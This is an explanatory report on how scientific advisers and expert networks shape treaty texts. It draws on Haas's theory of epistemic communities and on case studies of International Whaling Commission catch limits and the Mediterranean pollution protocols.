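# How Expert Networks and Scientific Advisers Shape the Text of Treaties

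## Experts in treaty making: terms and routes of influence

Scientists and other experts help make many international treaties, and some of their numbers, lists and definitions appear in the text that governments sign. Article 76 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example, allows a country with a wide continental margin to extend its rights over the seabed, up to certain maximum distances, to the point where the sedimentary rock is 1 per cent as thick as the distance back to the foot of the continental slope. The Irish geologist Piers Gardiner devised that ratio, and Ireland's delegation proposed it in the 1970s.

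Experts have no vote at a treaty conference. Their contributions reach the text only when a government proposes or agrees to them, so their influence is hard to measure and easy to exaggerate. In this report, "drafting influence" means a traceable effect of expert work on the words, numbers, lists or annexes of a treaty.

### How governments write a treaty

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It may be called a convention, agreement or protocol, but the title normally has no overriding legal effect, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. The *Guide for Negotiators of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Mace, Mrema and colleagues, 2007) divides the life of an environmental treaty into pre-negotiation, negotiation, adoption and signature, ratification, and entry into force. Other treaties go through much the same stages.

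In pre-negotiation, governments decide whether a problem needs joint action, and they often commission a scientific review first. In 1995, for example, the governing council of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) asked several organisations to assess whether the world needed a legal instrument on persistent organic pollutants, long-lived toxic chemicals such as DDT that build up in body fat. Their report became the starting point for the Stockholm Convention of 2001. Once governments want a treaty, diplomats in a body such as the UN General Assembly write the mandate, a decision that sets up a negotiating committee and defines what it will negotiate. Experts may have supplied the reasons for the mandate, but member states decide its wording.

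The committee elects a bureau, a few officers who organise the work, and forms working groups on particular issues. An international organisation usually provides the secretariat. Governments submit proposals, and the secretariat or the chair combines them into a negotiating text, with disputed passages in square brackets. The chair may also write a separate text to seek a compromise. Kulovesi, Recio and colleagues (2024), in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements Negotiator's Handbook*, list drafting groups and legal drafting groups among the bodies that do the detailed work. The full committee holds open meetings, but a few key delegations do much of the bargaining in private. A scientist has a chance of joining these private talks as a member of a delegation, but usually not as an observer.

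Adoption formally fixes the form and content of the text. At a conference, it requires a two-thirds vote of the states present unless the same majority chooses another rule, though many environmental negotiations try for consensus. Once the states have authenticated the text, usually by signing or initialling it, no state can change it alone. Each government then decides whether to ratify, and the treaty enters into force when enough have ratified. From that point, a conference of the parties, the regular meeting of the member states, takes the decisions. Scientific committees may recommend amendments, but the parties write and adopt them.

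Where an expert's contribution appears depends a good deal on how the drafters divide the treaty. A framework convention sets aims and procedures and leaves specific duties to later agreements. A protocol is a treaty attached to another treaty, usually with more specific duties. For example, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which sets timetables for ozone-depleting substances, is attached to a framework convention of 1985. Governments can therefore sign the framework while the science is unsettled and agree on specific figures later.

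A treaty's lists, numbers and methods often sit in a technical annex, which many treaties make easier to amend than the articles. The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species has three appendices that sort animals and plants by how much protection they need. The parties can change a listing by a two-thirds vote at a meeting, and the change takes effect 90 days later for every party that has not entered a reservation. An amendment to the articles takes effect only after two thirds of the parties have formally accepted it, and only for those that have. A biologist with new data on a species can therefore influence the appendices much more easily than the articles.

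Some treaties also create a treaty commission, a body of member states that makes recurring decisions, such as setting catch limits. Governments ask the scientists who advise a commission the same question every year or every few years, each time to decide on a new number.

### What makes a group of experts an epistemic community

Much of the research on experts in international politics uses a term that the political scientist Peter Haas made current. Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, defined an epistemic community as "a network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" whose knowledge of that domain carries authority in policy. Its members share four things:

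- principled beliefs, the values that give them a reason to act (that governments ought to keep the sea clean, say);
- causal beliefs, an account of which practices produce the problem and which policies would therefore reduce it;
- tests of validity, their own criteria for weighing evidence and deciding what counts as knowledge;
- a policy enterprise, a common set of practices directed at a set of problems, which they pursue in the belief that people will be better off for it.

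The members need not be natural scientists or come from several countries. In Haas's example, economists as a whole are too divided in their values to qualify, but the Keynesians among them, or one school of development economists, might. Haas studies the political influence of such a community's advice and does not claim that the advice is correct. The community sets its own tests of validity, so outsiders may accept that the tests exist without being able to apply them.

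Members of an interest group also share values and want a particular outcome, but they need not agree about cause and effect. Haas suggests distinguishing the two kinds of group by how they would respond to evidence that undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. This test is demanding, and an observer can apply it only where such evidence has appeared.

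A government's scientific adviser is an expert, or a group of experts, whom officials ask for advice. The adviser need not share a policy aim with anyone else. Governments create intergovernmental expert bodies, set their questions and often choose their members. The scientific advisory body of the Convention on Biological Diversity, for instance, is open to every party, so its participants represent states even when they are biologists.

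One person can be several of these at once. Haas expects members of an epistemic community to seek advisory posts, because that is how a small network gets policymakers to listen. Officials also recruit experts for their own purposes. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, a review of the literature, describes "governmental" communities whose members officials have picked to justify a decision already taken or to calm an emotive issue. These experts advise only on how to achieve goals the officials have already set. Dunlop also found that most authors use Haas's term loosely, for any experts who give policy advice, and seldom establish that the four shared elements are present.

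### How advice can change what a state wants

Haas's causal account begins with officials who do not know enough to identify their country's interests. Their success depends on what other states choose, and they can foresee only some of the consequences of their actions. Often they notice how little they understand only after a policy fails, a crisis occurs, or a scientific finding reaches the newspapers. Haas argues that ordinary power politics has less influence at such moments. Leaders cannot easily tell who their allies will be or which policy will help keep them in office, and established procedures may break down.

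Governments that are uncertain about a problem turn to specialists to explain how a physical process works and what is likely to follow from acting or waiting. A minister cannot learn this from raw measurements or from guesses about a rival's intentions. The explanation can change what a government takes its interest to be. For example, a ministry that regarded a pollutant as the neighbours' problem may learn that the wind carries it back. Experts may state the interest outright, or they may point to a feature of the problem and let officials draw the conclusion. Officials who have changed their minds may then persuade other governments, and experts who take posts in ministries and international secretariats help to keep the new view in place. Haas calls the three dynamics uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalization. He thinks the resulting cooperation may persist even after powerful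 states have lost the means to compel it.

A sceptic would reply that officials usually know what they want and choose experts who agree with them. Haas partly agrees: leaders do consult experts to legitimate a policy they already favour, to have someone to blame if it fails, or to put off a decision. But he argues that experts brought in for these reasons sometimes move the policy towards goals the officials never had in mind. The two views therefore differ on whether a state's position changed after the advice in a direction that its earlier interests do not explain.

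Even when experts persuade governments, a treaty may not follow. Haas cites Robert Rothstein's research on international commodity agreements, where an attempt at coordination collapsed after new knowledge showed that cooperation would bring no joint gains. He also accepts that the distribution of power between states strongly affects how far their behaviour reflects experts' preferences. In his view, experts can shape the form of particular policy choices more easily than they can overcome a powerful state's resistance. Later researchers have tested this account against cases and data, with mixed results.

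### Four routes into the text

Haas lists several things that experts do for negotiators, including framing the issue, proposing policies and identifying points on which bargaining can focus. Their influence on treaty texts can be divided into four routes: defining the problem, supplying the options, supplying words and numbers, and designing bodies that continue to give advice.

Experts help define the problem mostly before negotiations open. If they persuade governments that certain chemicals are dangerous because they persist and travel, the sensible response is a treaty on long-range transport rather than local clean-up rules. This influence shows in a treaty's title, preamble, definitions and scope. It can be very large, but it is the hardest kind to document because all sides may take the definition for granted by the time anyone drafts an article.

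Experts influence which options governments compare. They may propose a measure nobody had considered or rule one out as unworkable, which Haas regards as a source of influence in its own right. He quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". Governments still choose, but from a shorter list. The adopted text does not show which options were dropped, so historians have to look for them in the proposals and working papers.

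Experts' influence on a treaty is easiest to trace when they supply its wording and numbers. The Stockholm Convention's negotiators set up a Criteria Expert Group to work out how governments should identify further chemicals for control, and Annex D of the convention now contains technical criteria for doing so. For example, one indication that a chemical is persistent is a half-life of more than two months in water, or more than six months in soil or sediment. Such precision shows that someone with technical knowledge drafted some of the text, but not that experts decided how strict the treaty would be, since governments can choose a threshold partly based on which of their own products it covers.

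Experts can extend their influence past the date of signature by designing bodies that continue to give advice. Under the Stockholm Convention, a review committee of government-designated experts assesses each newly proposed chemical against the Annex D criteria and sends a recommendation to the conference of the parties, which may decline to follow it. Adler and Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program*, argued that the influence of epistemic communities persists mainly through the institutions they help create. If so, an article that sets up a committee may matter more over the decades than any number in the original annex.

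### Checking a claim of influence

Participants in a negotiation have reasons to overstate what experts achieved. Scientists like to think their work mattered, and governments like to present a political bargain as a scientific conclusion. Haas calls the methods for studying expert influence straightforward but painstaking: identify the members of the expert community and their beliefs, follow their activities, and look for credible outcomes that their influence prevented. For a treaty text, this means tracing where the wording came from, comparing it with what states wanted earlier, and asking what the text would have said without the experts.

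Dunlop counts the committee that planned Europe's monetary union among the "governmental" communities, and its case shows why no single check is enough. In 1988 the European Community's heads of government asked a group under Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, to propose concrete stages towards economic and monetary union. Most members were central bank governors. The committee proposed three stages, and the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 also provides for three.

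Tracing the wording means following a phrase or number back through the drafts to its first appearance, then finding out who wrote it. By this measure, the Delors committee was very influential. However, a match between a report and a treaty can overstate the experts' influence if they wrote down what governments had already agreed, or if both texts drew on an older document.

Researchers therefore make comparisons with states' earlier positions, using speeches, instructions to delegations and first proposals to see what governments wanted before the advice arrived. The heads of government had confirmed monetary union as an objective before the committee first met, so the committee's influence was on how to achieve it. Haas recommends comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not, and comparing policy before, during and after its activity. A policy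 change that occurred only where and when the experts were active is stronger evidence of their influence than one that occurred everywhere. Even then, an election or a change in an industry's costs may explain the shift.

Researchers have to judge what a treaty would have contained without the experts, but they can base that judgement on evidence. Rival drafts show what else was proposed, and older plans show which ideas were already in circulation. In 1970 a committee under Pierre Werner, the prime minister of Luxembourg, had also proposed a monetary union in stages, so a treaty would probably have included some staged plan even without Delors. It is less clear that politicians working alone would have produced the same institutional detail. Dunlop considers this kind of counterfactual analysis valuable and notes that researchers have seldom used it.

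## Whaling quotas and the whaling scientists, 1946–1994

Fifteen governments signed the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) in Washington. It set up the International Whaling Commission, in which each member government has one vote. An annex called the Schedule contains the working rules, such as open seasons, minimum lengths and the Antarctic catch limit. The commission can amend the Schedule without new ratification. Amendments must be "based on scientific findings", but the convention left governments free to set limits far above the scientists' advice, and later to set a limit of zero that the scientists had not asked for.

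### The science clause and its neighbours

Under Article V, any amendment to the Schedule must serve the conservation, development and "optimum utilization" of whales, rest on scientific findings, and take into account the interests of the whaling industry and of people who buy whale products. It may not give quotas to particular ships or land stations. The article does not rank science above industry, or specify who makes the findings and who judges whether an amendment rests on them. A commission could therefore read a report recommending a catch of 5,000 whales, vote for 15,000, and still claim to have met every condition.

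The convention did not create a scientific committee either. According to Donovan and Hammond's *Scientific Committee Handbook*, the commission set one up in 1950, partly because of the science clause. The national commissioners chose its members, so it was not independent of the governments it advised.

Amendments need three quarters of the votes cast, but a government can escape one by objecting. An amendment normally takes effect after 90 days. If a government objects in that time, the others get at least another 90 days to object, and the amendment then binds only the governments that have not objected. No whaling state wanted to accept a limit that a rival had escaped, so one objection tended to lead to more. In 1955 the commission voted to lower the Antarctic limit to 14,500 units from the 1956/57 season. The Netherlands objected, and seven other countries followed.

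The science clause governs only amendments to the Schedule, so it did not apply to the first Antarctic limit, which was part of the original Schedule. Scientists had nevertheless suggested the number. The British biologist Sidney Holt, in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, traces it to the senior scientists of the British, Norwegian and American delegations at a conference in 1944. They did not know how many whales there were. They reasoned that a limit of 16,000 units would halve the catch of 1937/38 and that the stocks had probably grown during the war. The Norwegian delegate later admitted that the figure was a little too high. Holt took part in later events and is openly critical of the industry, but his account of this number agrees with the whaling historians he cites.

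### The blue whale unit

The limit was in blue whale units, which whaling companies had devised in the 1930s to share out oil production. One blue whale counted as two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, roughly in proportion to the oil each gave. The unit suited an industry worried about the price of oil, but it had a serious fault as a conservation measure, as figures from 1956 show.

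That year a group of the commission's scientists worked out what separate limits for each species might look like: 1,500 blue whales, 1,250 humpbacks and 26,000 fin whales. In blue whale units these come to 1,500 + 500 + 13,000, or 15,000 in all. A single limit of 15,000 units would have allowed the fleets to kill 3,000 blue whales, twice as many as the scientists thought wise, if they offset the extra 1,500 units by killing 3,000 fewer fin whales. Separate limits would have required them to stop at 1,500 blue whales.

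Scarcity did not protect the blue whale either, because once there were too few to pay for an Antarctic voyage, the fleets still went south for fin whales and later for sei whales. A gunner who came across a blue whale could earn a whole unit from one chase. The commission shortened the blue whale season several times but rejected limits by species as impractical. In 1971 it decided to replace the unit, starting with the 1972/73 season.

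### The Committee of Three

In the 1950s the scientists often softened their advice before the commission saw it. In 1954 they thought a catch of 11,000 to 12,000 units might be sustainable, but they recommended 14,500 because they expected governments to refuse a larger cut. The commission set 15,000. The Dutch scientist E. J. Slijper repeatedly dissented, saying the evidence of decline was too weak to support a recommendation. In 1958 the majority warned that catches were too high but named no figure. The commission voted to keep the limit at 14,500, but all five countries with Antarctic fleets objected and it went back to 15,000. Norway and the Netherlands left the commission the next year over how to share the catch.

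Britain then proposed bringing in outsiders. In 1960 the commission agreed to appoint three specialists from countries with no Antarctic fleet, all experts in population dynamics, the mathematics of how births, deaths and catches change the size of a stock. It also declared that it would bring the catch limit into line with their findings by 31 July 1964. Japan supported the plan only in principle because it did not want to commit itself to advice it had not yet seen. The members were Douglas Chapman of the United States, K. R. Allen of New Zealand and Holt, who was British but worked for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. John Gulland, of the British fisheries laboratory at Lowestoft, joined later, and the group became the Committee of Four.

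They applied methods that fisheries scientists had developed for fish. Layers in a whale's waxy ear plug show its age, and the mix of ages in the catch indicates how many whales die each year. A boat's average catch per day of hunting indicates how plentiful the whales are. For example, if fleets kill 20,000 whales and the daily catch per boat then falls by a fifth, the stock was probably around 100,000 before the hunt, provided that births and natural deaths roughly cancel out. The sustainable yield, which is the number of whales fleets can take each year without shrinking the stock, equals the number of young whales that join the stock minus the number of natural deaths. The committee and the commission's own scientists put more than a million items of data onto punch cards for computer analysis. The whaling countries were slow to release £8,000 for a joint meeting, which delayed the project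 by about a year.

The committee's final report reached governments in 1963. It found that blue and humpback whales were in danger of extinction and needed complete protection for many years. The fin whale stock could sustain a catch of about 5,000 a year, or 2,500 units, but would recover only if catches were well below that. If the fleets kept taking more, the stock would be close to extinction in 10 to 20 years. The committee could not give a figure for sei whales.

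The commissioners considered limits of 4,000, 10,000 and 12,000 units for the next season and adopted 10,000, which Japan and the Soviet Union had proposed. The objection procedure influenced the vote, although no country used it. Holt reports that many who preferred 4,000 voted for 10,000 because they expected at least three whaling countries to object to anything lower, which would have restored the old limit of 15,000.

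In 1964 the members could not agree on any limit. Gulland says in *Plight of the whales* that the four remaining whaling countries rejected the recommended cuts. Those countries then agreed among themselves on 8,000 blue whale units, according to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics No. LVI* (1965).

| Antarctic season | Committee's advice | Limit | Catch |
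|---|---|---|---|
| 1961/62 | none yet | suspended during talks on shares | 15,253 |
| 1962/63 | none yet | 15,000 | 11,306 |
| 1963/64 | below 2,500 for fin whales to recover; no blue or humpback whales | 10,000 | 8,429 |
| 1964/65 | further cuts | none from the commission; 8,000 by agreement of the whaling countries | less than those countries expected |

In 1962/63 and 1963/64 the fleets could not find enough whales to reach the limit, so the limit did not restrict the catch. In 1964/65 they made up much of the shortfall with sei whales. According to *New whaling agreements*, they killed about 20,000 that season, a third of the Antarctic stock. Because six sei whales counted as one unit, these amounted to only about 3,300 units.

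In 1963 the International Whaling Commission banned blue whaling in Antarctic waters except in one sector, where Japan wanted to hunt a smaller subspecies. It extended the ban to that sector the following year. Japan, Norway, Britain and the Soviet Union objected, so the complete ban did not bind them, according to a notice in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium of treaties.

The whaling countries had reasons for resisting a lower catch limit. The Netherlands had only one Antarctic expedition, so it could not reduce its fleet by laying up one of several ships, as Norway could. The Soviet Union had just built large factory ships, which process whales at sea. Article V barred the commission from dividing the catch among countries, so they had to negotiate shares elsewhere, and each worried about the total until it knew its own share. Japanese scientists also estimated a much higher sustainable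 yield for fin whales. Holt notes that even their estimate was below the limit the commission had adopted, so the scientific dispute cannot explain the decision.

At a special meeting in May 1965, nearly a year after its own deadline, the commission made a partial concession. Its advisers had recommended at most 2,500 units for 1965/66, and it agreed on 4,500. In the amendment, which is also in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium, it promised further cuts that would bring the 1967/68 catch below "the combined sustainable yields of the fin and sei stocks". The scientists' influence on the drafting is easy to trace here, because the measure they had used to assess the stocks became part of the Schedule. Their effect on the catch is harder to judge, because catches were already falling as the whales disappeared, and some cut would probably have come without any committee. Holt adds that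 the committee's estimates later proved far too optimistic.

### The moratorium of 1982

By the 1970s, pressure on the commission came increasingly from governments that wanted whaling to stop. In 1972 the UN Conference on the Human Environment called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. According to Goodman's *Evolution of the IWC Scientific Committee* (2017), the committee agreed by consensus that science could not justify a blanket ban. In 1974 the commission instead adopted a procedure that sorted stocks into three classes by abundance, with the scientists advising on each stock. Goodman has served on Japan's delegation since 1998 and writes as a critic of the anti-whaling majority.

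Goodman counts 29 moratorium proposals between 1972 and 1982, of which one passed. Countries opposed to whaling had joined the commission in the meantime, and their votes made a three-quarters majority possible. On 23 July 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop commercial whaling from 1986, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. The amendment set every commercial catch limit at zero. According to a commission paper on the United Nations website, its wording implied that better knowledge might later allow higher limits for some stocks.

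Whaling states and some others thought the moratorium went beyond the science. Goodman stresses that the Scientific Committee had not advised that a general moratorium was necessary. Canada had voted against earlier proposals for that reason. Fisheries and Oceans Canada described marine mammals as a resource that people may harvest within conservation limits, and held that a ban needed a clear recommendation from the committee. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Whaling authority pushes a touchy ban on hunting* that Japan, with Soviet support, warned that a ban would break up the commission and bring back unregulated whaling.

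The supporters' main scientific argument was that nobody knew enough to set a safe limit. The commission's history gave them good evidence, since its scientists had overestimated what the stocks could bear and governments had exceeded even those estimates. Later disclosures that Soviet fleets had under-reported their catches strengthened the case. The committee had recommended zero catches of sperm whales in most oceans, so it did not object to stopping the hunt where it thought the state of a stock required it. Many supporters also thought that the killing was cruel or that whales belonged to humanity as a whole, and research on stock sizes could not settle either point.

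The moratorium did not clearly violate the science clause. A finding that the data are too poor to set a safe limit is arguably a scientific finding, and Article V does not require the committee's consent. Its wording allowed opponents of the whaling states to vote for a quota of zero, just as it had allowed those states to vote for 10,000 units in 1963.

### A procedure the commission would not adopt

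After the vote, the commission asked the Scientific Committee for a safer way to calculate catch limits. The committee spent eight years on the Revised Management Procedure, a rule fixed in advance for calculating limits from data. It designed the rule to allow for the gaps it expected in the data and tested it in computer simulations. Some fisheries bodies later adopted similar rules. According to The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*, the procedure would allow no catch from a population below 54 per cent of its size before hunting began, and its quotas would let populations grow to more than 70 per cent of that size.

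Member governments put off the matter at their 1992 meeting in Glasgow with a compromise that kept the ban in place. A year later in Kyoto, they declined to adopt the procedure, although the Scientific Committee had backed it unanimously. The committee's chairman, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned as chairman but remained a member. He wrote that the commission had treated the committee's advice "with contempt", and told The Independent that its reasons were political. He also pointed out that adopting the procedure would not have ended the moratorium. Governments would still have had to debate humane killing and agree on international observers to check the catches.

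A reader replied in a letter to The Independent, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, asking whether Hammond expected a minority of whaling nations to run the commission, and adding that nobody outside the committee had yet established what its simulations were supposed to show. It is fair to ask who should decide whether to hunt whales, but that does not answer Hammond's complaint. The governments had received the method they asked for, and they could have accepted it while keeping the ban. Their hesitation makes more sense if they feared that approval would remove the best remaining argument for zero catches. Norway had objected to the moratorium and so was not bound by it. Without waiting, it allowed its whalers 296 minke whales in 1993, 160 for commercial sale and the rest for research.

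In 1994 the commission adopted the procedure after all, at the same meeting that created a whale sanctuary around Antarctica. *Whales for missiles* (1994), in the advocacy newspaper Animal People, attributed the adoption to strong American pressure and said the moratorium might end within a year. But the International Whaling Commission's *Annual Report 1999* (1999) explains that the commission would not use the procedure until it had settled other matters, including inspection and observers. Commercial catch limits stayed at zero in the meantime.

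## Marine scientists and the Mediterranean pollution treaties, 1974–1996

Marine scientists in the Mediterranean were involved before there was a treaty, unlike the whaling scientists, who advised a commission under a treaty that governments had already signed. UNEP funded much of the marine scientists' research while governments negotiated. The coastal states signed a framework convention in 1976 and a protocol on pollution from land in 1980. Peter Haas drew largely on this case to develop his account of epistemic communities, which are networks of experts with shared beliefs and a common policy aim. Later researchers have questioned how much the experts achieved.

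### What governments and scientists thought the problem was

In the early 1970s people could see oil films and debris on the water and tar balls on the beaches, but nobody had established where most of the pollution came from. Kütting explains in *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements* that governments assumed the oil came from ships, because the Mediterranean was one of the world's busiest tanker routes. According to Haas, they also believed that currents carried pollution around the whole sea, and that each country therefore suffered from its neighbours' waste.

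This belief was plausible because the Mediterranean is nearly enclosed. *Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Frantzi, 2007) includes one estimate that the water takes about 80 years to renew itself. However, pollution from land tends to stay concentrated near the coast, so the belief probably exaggerated how much countries harmed one another. It still helped the cause of a treaty, because a government that thinks its beaches depend on its neighbours' behaviour has a reason to negotiate with them.

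The Food and Agriculture Organization prepared a first draft treaty in 1974. Later that year the Mediterranean governments asked UNEP to lead the work instead, and 40 marine experts from the region helped it write a much broader plan. According to Frantzi's *Theoretical perspectives on international environmental regime effectiveness*, scientific meetings had by then identified many other pollutants besides oil and found that the most important sources were on land. This was less convenient for governments, because they could deal with oil from ships through rules for tankers and ports, but pollution from land would mean regulating factories, farms and city sewers.

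### MED POL and the survey of land-based sources

In 1975 sixteen coastal states adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan, which combined research, economic planning and work on a treaty. Its research arm, the Co-ordinated Pollution Monitoring and Research Programme (MED POL), began with seven pilot projects. Each government named national research centres to take part, and UNEP ran the projects with other international bodies, including the World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's marine laboratory in Monaco trained staff and compared results from different laboratories, because one country's mercury readings were of little use to the others unless they all measured mercury the same way.

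Many southern and eastern countries had few marine scientists and little equipment, so UNEP gave them most of the resources. The political scientist Jon Birger Skjærseth, whose work Frantzi reviews, suggests that this aid was one reason poorer countries joined. They received training and instruments, and UNEP paid the cost until 1979. Joining the plan therefore does not show that a government had accepted the scientists' view of pollution. But MED POL gave scientists from countries hostile to one another common methods and a reason to meet, and it linked each of them to their own government.

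A separate project, MED X, made the first estimate of how much pollution reached the sea and from where. It attributed up to 80 per cent to activities on land. Frantzi notes that the first report used a rapid assessment method instead of measured data. Such methods generally multiply a figure like a city's population or a factory's output by a standard discharge per person or per tonne. UNEP could get an answer quickly this way, but its accuracy depended on the standard figures. The report contained errors and was later withdrawn. By then its main conclusion had alarmed UNEP and the governments. That conclusion did more than any other scientific result to redirect the negotiations. Later MED POL reports also found that most pollution came from land.

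### The Barcelona Convention and its first protocols

The governments signed the Barcelona Convention and two protocols in 1976. The convention names the main sources of pollution, including those on land, and leaves the detailed duties to protocols. The first protocol bans ships and aircraft from dumping certain substances, such as mercury, cadmium and persistent plastics, and requires a permit for others. The second commits states to warn each other of oil spills and to cooperate in cleaning them up.

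Both protocols reflect the governments' original concern with ships, but Kütting points out that neither covers routine discharges, such as the oil that tankers release when loading and unloading. A global treaty, Marpol, regulates these discharges, but eight Mediterranean states had not signed it when she wrote.

The scientists' influence is easier to see in the convention's article on monitoring, in which the parties promise to "endeavour to establish a pollution monitoring system" and to name national authorities to run it. This gave MED POL a basis in the treaty, although "endeavour" commits the parties only to try, and the article sets no minimum number of stations or samples.

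### Who wrote the 1980 protocol?

The protocol on land-based sources followed in 1980 and entered into force in 1983. It covers discharges from coastal outfalls, rivers and run-off, and it sorts pollutants into two annexes:

- Annex I lists substances that states are to eliminate. They include compounds of mercury and cadmium, organohalogens (a group that includes DDT), used lubricating oils, radioactive substances and substances that cause cancer.
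- Annex II lists substances that states are to limit strictly. They include other heavy metals, pesticides, crude oil, cyanides, detergents that do not break down, disease-causing microbes and waste heat.

The drafters used scientific criteria for Annex I, listing substances that were poisonous, long-lasting and liable to build up in living things. Kütting reports that they took their choice of substances from European Community legislation and from similar rules for the north-east Atlantic, so the scientific basis for the lists came from outside the Mediterranean programme, MED POL. The Mediterranean scientists deserve more credit for the existence and scope of the protocol than for its lists, since governments that still thought of pollution as oil from tankers would have had little reason to negotiate a protocol.

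Political bargaining had more influence on the protocol's scope and strictness. France, a major funder of MED POL, had firm views on which pollutants and pathways the protocol should cover. Haas found in *Saving the Mediterranean* (1990) that France blocked money for studies whose results might have weakened its negotiating position. Researchers therefore never completed MED POL's early projects on airborne pollution, the role of sediment and how selected pollutants behave in the open sea. The protocol mentions airborne pollution, but Article 4 left the conditions for covering it to a later annex.

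Interests also differed between north and south. The north-western countries had most of the heavy industry, while many southern and eastern states were still trying to build theirs and did not want to bear the cost of northern standards. As a compromise, Article 7 requires common standards to take into account each party's economic capacity and need for development, as well as the sea's capacity to absorb waste. The protocol itself sets no emission limits or deadlines. States agreed to adopt guidelines and standards "progressively", so a government could accept all of Annex I without knowing when it would have to stop discharging any of the substances listed there.

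### Haas's case for the experts

Haas's *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989) argues that governments complied with the Mediterranean agreements and strengthened their own pollution policies because the Action Plan "altered the balance of power within the Mediterranean governments". The plan gave ecologists and marine scientists money, data and international contacts. Governments that needed expertise on pollution then consulted them or appointed them to new environmental bodies. In these roles, the experts pressed for stronger controls at home and stronger rules abroad. On this account, the treaty's weak wording mattered less than it seems, because the treaty influenced states by changing who advised them.

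Haas followed the negotiations and compared countries by how much influence the experts had in each government. In his 1990 book he also compared his explanation with two others, which Frantzi summarises. Support for the plan grew in France as well as in weaker states, whereas an explanation based on power predicted that cooperation would serve France, the strongest state in the region, and weaken as French dominance declined. The negotiations ended in a compromise that represented both sides, although the agreements should have favoured the north if rich countries had used the plan to control poor ones. Haas found that governments supported the plan most where experts had the most influence, as his own explanation predicted.

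Algeria and Egypt are especially important to the argument. France already had a well-developed scientific establishment and an environment ministry before the plan, so its support is not very surprising. Algeria and Egypt had stronger reasons to put industry first, but Haas reported that both became more supportive of pollution control as marine scientists and their allies gained influence at home. A change within one country is better evidence than a difference between two, because much else about the country stays the same.

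The direction of causation is still uncertain. A government that has begun to worry about dirty beaches may appoint marine scientists and support the plan for the same reason. Ruling this out would require evidence that experts took up their posts first and then won an argument against officials who disagreed. Skjærseth offers another explanation for some countries, where other organisations, such as the European Union, also required much of the national legislation. This could explain new laws in France, Italy or Greece, but not in Algeria or Egypt, which is another reason those two cases matter.

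### Kütting's objection

Kütting accepts that the Action Plan kept governments cooperating in a region with many conflicts, but she objects to calling this success. She distinguishes an agreement's institutional effectiveness (how well it works as an institution and changes its members' behaviour) from its environmental effectiveness (whether it prevents or repairs environmental damage). She argues that researchers who study only the institution consider what governments found feasible but overlook what the sea needed.

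The 1980 protocol is her main example. By the usual measures it worked, since governments met regularly to review it and it regulated sources that no regional treaty had covered before. But it set no deadline for any phase-out, and the reviews had produced no amendments for many years. She makes a similar complaint about the research. MED POL trained scientists and published technical reports, but in her words it "delivers results which are not acted on". The governments had planned for the research to guide the legal and economic work, but she found the parts of the plan too poorly connected for this to happen.

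This is a serious problem for any claim that experts continued to shape the rules. However, Kütting's conclusion that the protocol brought no environmental benefit goes further than her evidence, because she infers it from the protocol's weak provisions and does not compare pollution levels before and after. A government could have built sewage works because of pressure or advice that began with the plan, even though no article required it to. Haas argues that experts' influence ran through national ministries, so the treaty text alone cannot refute him. A long series of measurements from the sea would help.

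### Frantzi and Lovett look for the data

MED POL was supposed to provide those measurements. In *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, Frantzi and Lovett (2008) asked whether the experts who had helped create the Action Plan, or the data they collected, were still driving it decades later. They analysed MED POL's pollution data statistically, read its policy documents and scientific publications, and interviewed people who worked on the programme. Frantzi's thesis includes the accepted text of the article.

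The public database covered 1975 to 1993. It had about 10,000 samples from 74 species of sea creatures tested for metals and other trace elements, and about 4,000 samples from 49 species tested for chlorinated chemicals such as DDT. These samples were hard to compare because different species, and even different tissues of the same animal, take up pollutants at different rates. Mercury also tends to increase with the size of a fish, so a catch of larger fish can be mistaken for a rise in pollution. A fair comparison needs the same tissue from the same species at the same place over many years, and hardly any station had that. Of the 812 stations that tested for trace elements, 727 had fewer than 25 observations across the whole period, counting every substance and species together.

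Frantzi and Lovett then examined the best data series they could find. The mercury series came from a station in Haifa and had 98 measurements from one species of fish over six years, with no obvious trend. The series for PCBs, a group of long-lived industrial chemicals, came from a station run by a Madrid research centre and had 16 measurements over three years. They concluded that the data could not show whether the Mediterranean as a whole had become cleaner or dirtier.

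The documents showed that the gaps had continued. Only eleven countries, about half the parties, signed monitoring agreements with MED POL between 1999 and 2004. Most of the others monitored their own waters but did not report the results to the programme. Only four countries supplied data on what their towns and factories discharged in 2001–2003. Monitoring was supposed to inform the national pollution assessments and action plans that the parties had asked for, but every country completed them despite these gaps.

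For the third part of the study, they held 25 interviews with administrators and scientists in Athens. From the three methods together, Frantzi and Lovett concluded that Haas's theory explains how the Action Plan was formed but not how it operated by the 2000s. The second half of that conclusion has better support, because their methods mostly examined the programme in operation. Their agreement with Haas about its origins seems to rest largely on his own history. They also tested the influence of monitoring data more directly than the influence of people. An expert in a ministry can persuade a minister with general knowledge or someone else's figures, as the MED X estimate had shown in the 1970s. Still, if governments had regarded MED POL's scientists as essential to their decisions, more of them would probably have sent in their results.

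### The revision of 1996

The governments revised the land-based sources protocol in 1996. The new title added "activities" to "sources", and the annexes now list sectors of activity, such as agriculture, energy production and waste treatment, as well as categories of substances. This fits what the scientists had said since the 1970s about where pollution came from, but the more immediate influences were diplomatic. The Rio conference of 1992 had already led the parties to rewrite the Barcelona Convention, and governments had adopted a global programme on land-based pollution in Washington in 1995.

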